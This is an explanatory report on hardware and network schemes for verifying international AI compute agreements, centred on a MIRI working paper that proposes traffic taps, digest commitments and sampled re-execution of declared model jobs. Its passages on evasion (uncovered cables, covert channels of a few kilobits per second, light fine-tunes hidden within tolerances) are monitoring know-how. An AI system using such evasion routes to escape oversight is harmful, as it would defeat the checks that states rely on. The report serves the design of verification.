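Rival states would have to agree that the Guarantee Processor contains no back door. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each bloc could make its own processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price. The states would still need to trust the enclosure around the two processors. Perhaps one bloc's enclosure could be put inside the other's.

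In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya recommends giving up on mutually trusted chips. Researchers have shown that someone with access to a chip factory can hide a malicious change that even an electron microscope would probably miss. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya quotes a review's conclusion that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

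Cankaya's alternative is to record what enters and leaves a group of servers and check samples of it later:

1. Network taps copy the traffic between the servers and the outside world. They compute digests of it and send only these to the verifier.
2. The owner receives the same digests and recomputes them, to confirm that the taps are not leaking anything else.
3. The owner keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it, along with a record of which jobs produced it.
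4. Later, the verifier picks digests at random. The owner must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the owner's building.
5. Computers belonging to the owner, the verifier and a third party each run the declared job again. If their conclusions agree, a short verdict goes to both sides.

The digests serve as commitments, so the owner cannot later substitute different data. Each side has to trust only its own computers and some simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

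If the owner ran an altered model, running the approved one on the same input should produce a different answer. The verifier can catch frequent cheating by checking a small share of the work. If a fraction p of the jobs break the rules, the chance that n random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance is 95%, however large the data centre is.

Cankaya's design target is a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Tapping the traffic inside a large training cluster would be much harder than tapping the outside connections of a few hundred accelerators that serve a finished model.

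The scheme depends on guards, cameras and inspections, because an owner who can run an extra cable can avoid the taps. Data could also leak through hidden channels such as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold these below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. One kilobit per second is about 125 characters of plain text per second, too little for a large covert service but enough to carry one model's written answers.

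Unlike an interlock, this system cannot stop a job. It relies on the owner's fear of discovery, which Cankaya thinks is enough for a state that wants to stay in an agreement. It would not deter a state that had decided to leave, and it would not cover a private server that nobody had tapped.

### The difficulty of exact re-execution

Running a job again does not always give exactly the same result. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of requests it processes together. A small difference can change which word a language model chooses, and then the rest of its answer.

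Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the order:

- the model of accelerator
- the exact weights, in the format used to run them
- how the operator divided the model among accelerators
- the versions of all the software, including any custom GPU kernels
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a finished model is running, and it can be recorded as a single number. The operator must also avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in a proof-of-concept emulator that is not yet efficient.

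Sustaining this across the whole software stack is harder. The taps record network packets, and an ordinary operating system can divide the same answer into packets differently each time. To reproduce the packets exactly, the operator would have to replace the standard networking software. Cankaya says forthcoming research demonstrates such a replacement. The operator could store the packets instead, but the verifier would then need another way to rule out hidden messages in how the data was divided.

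Much of the traffic is also unrelated to the model. It includes administrators' remote sessions, file transfers and the messages that coordinate the servers. Cankaya asks readers how feasible it would be to explain all of it.

After installation, every update to a driver, library or kernel could change the rounding, so the operator would also have to keep each version working for as long as the verifier might ask about it. A laboratory that rewrites its kernels daily would have to archive its whole software environment just as often.

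Innocent mismatches would cause both technical and diplomatic problems. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of jobs a day. If one check in 100,000 failed because of a software bug or a memory error, a million checks a day would produce ten unexplained failures. An agreement could collapse if the verifier treated each failure as cheating, but if it dismissed them, a cheater could pass off a real violation as a malfunction.

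A statistical comparison would avoid many of these disputes by accepting small numerical differences. It can still detect a substituted model or a different level of quantisation if the substitution or change affects the numbers enough. But the tolerance leaves some room for hidden information, and a very light fine-tune might go undetected.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers by letting the owner show that a committed model produced a given answer without revealing the weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. One GPU could produce about 108 such proofs a day, so the 3,000 checks in the earlier example would occupy 28 GPUs for a day. These proofs work with whole numbers and do not reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly. How to do that inside a proof remains an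 open problem.
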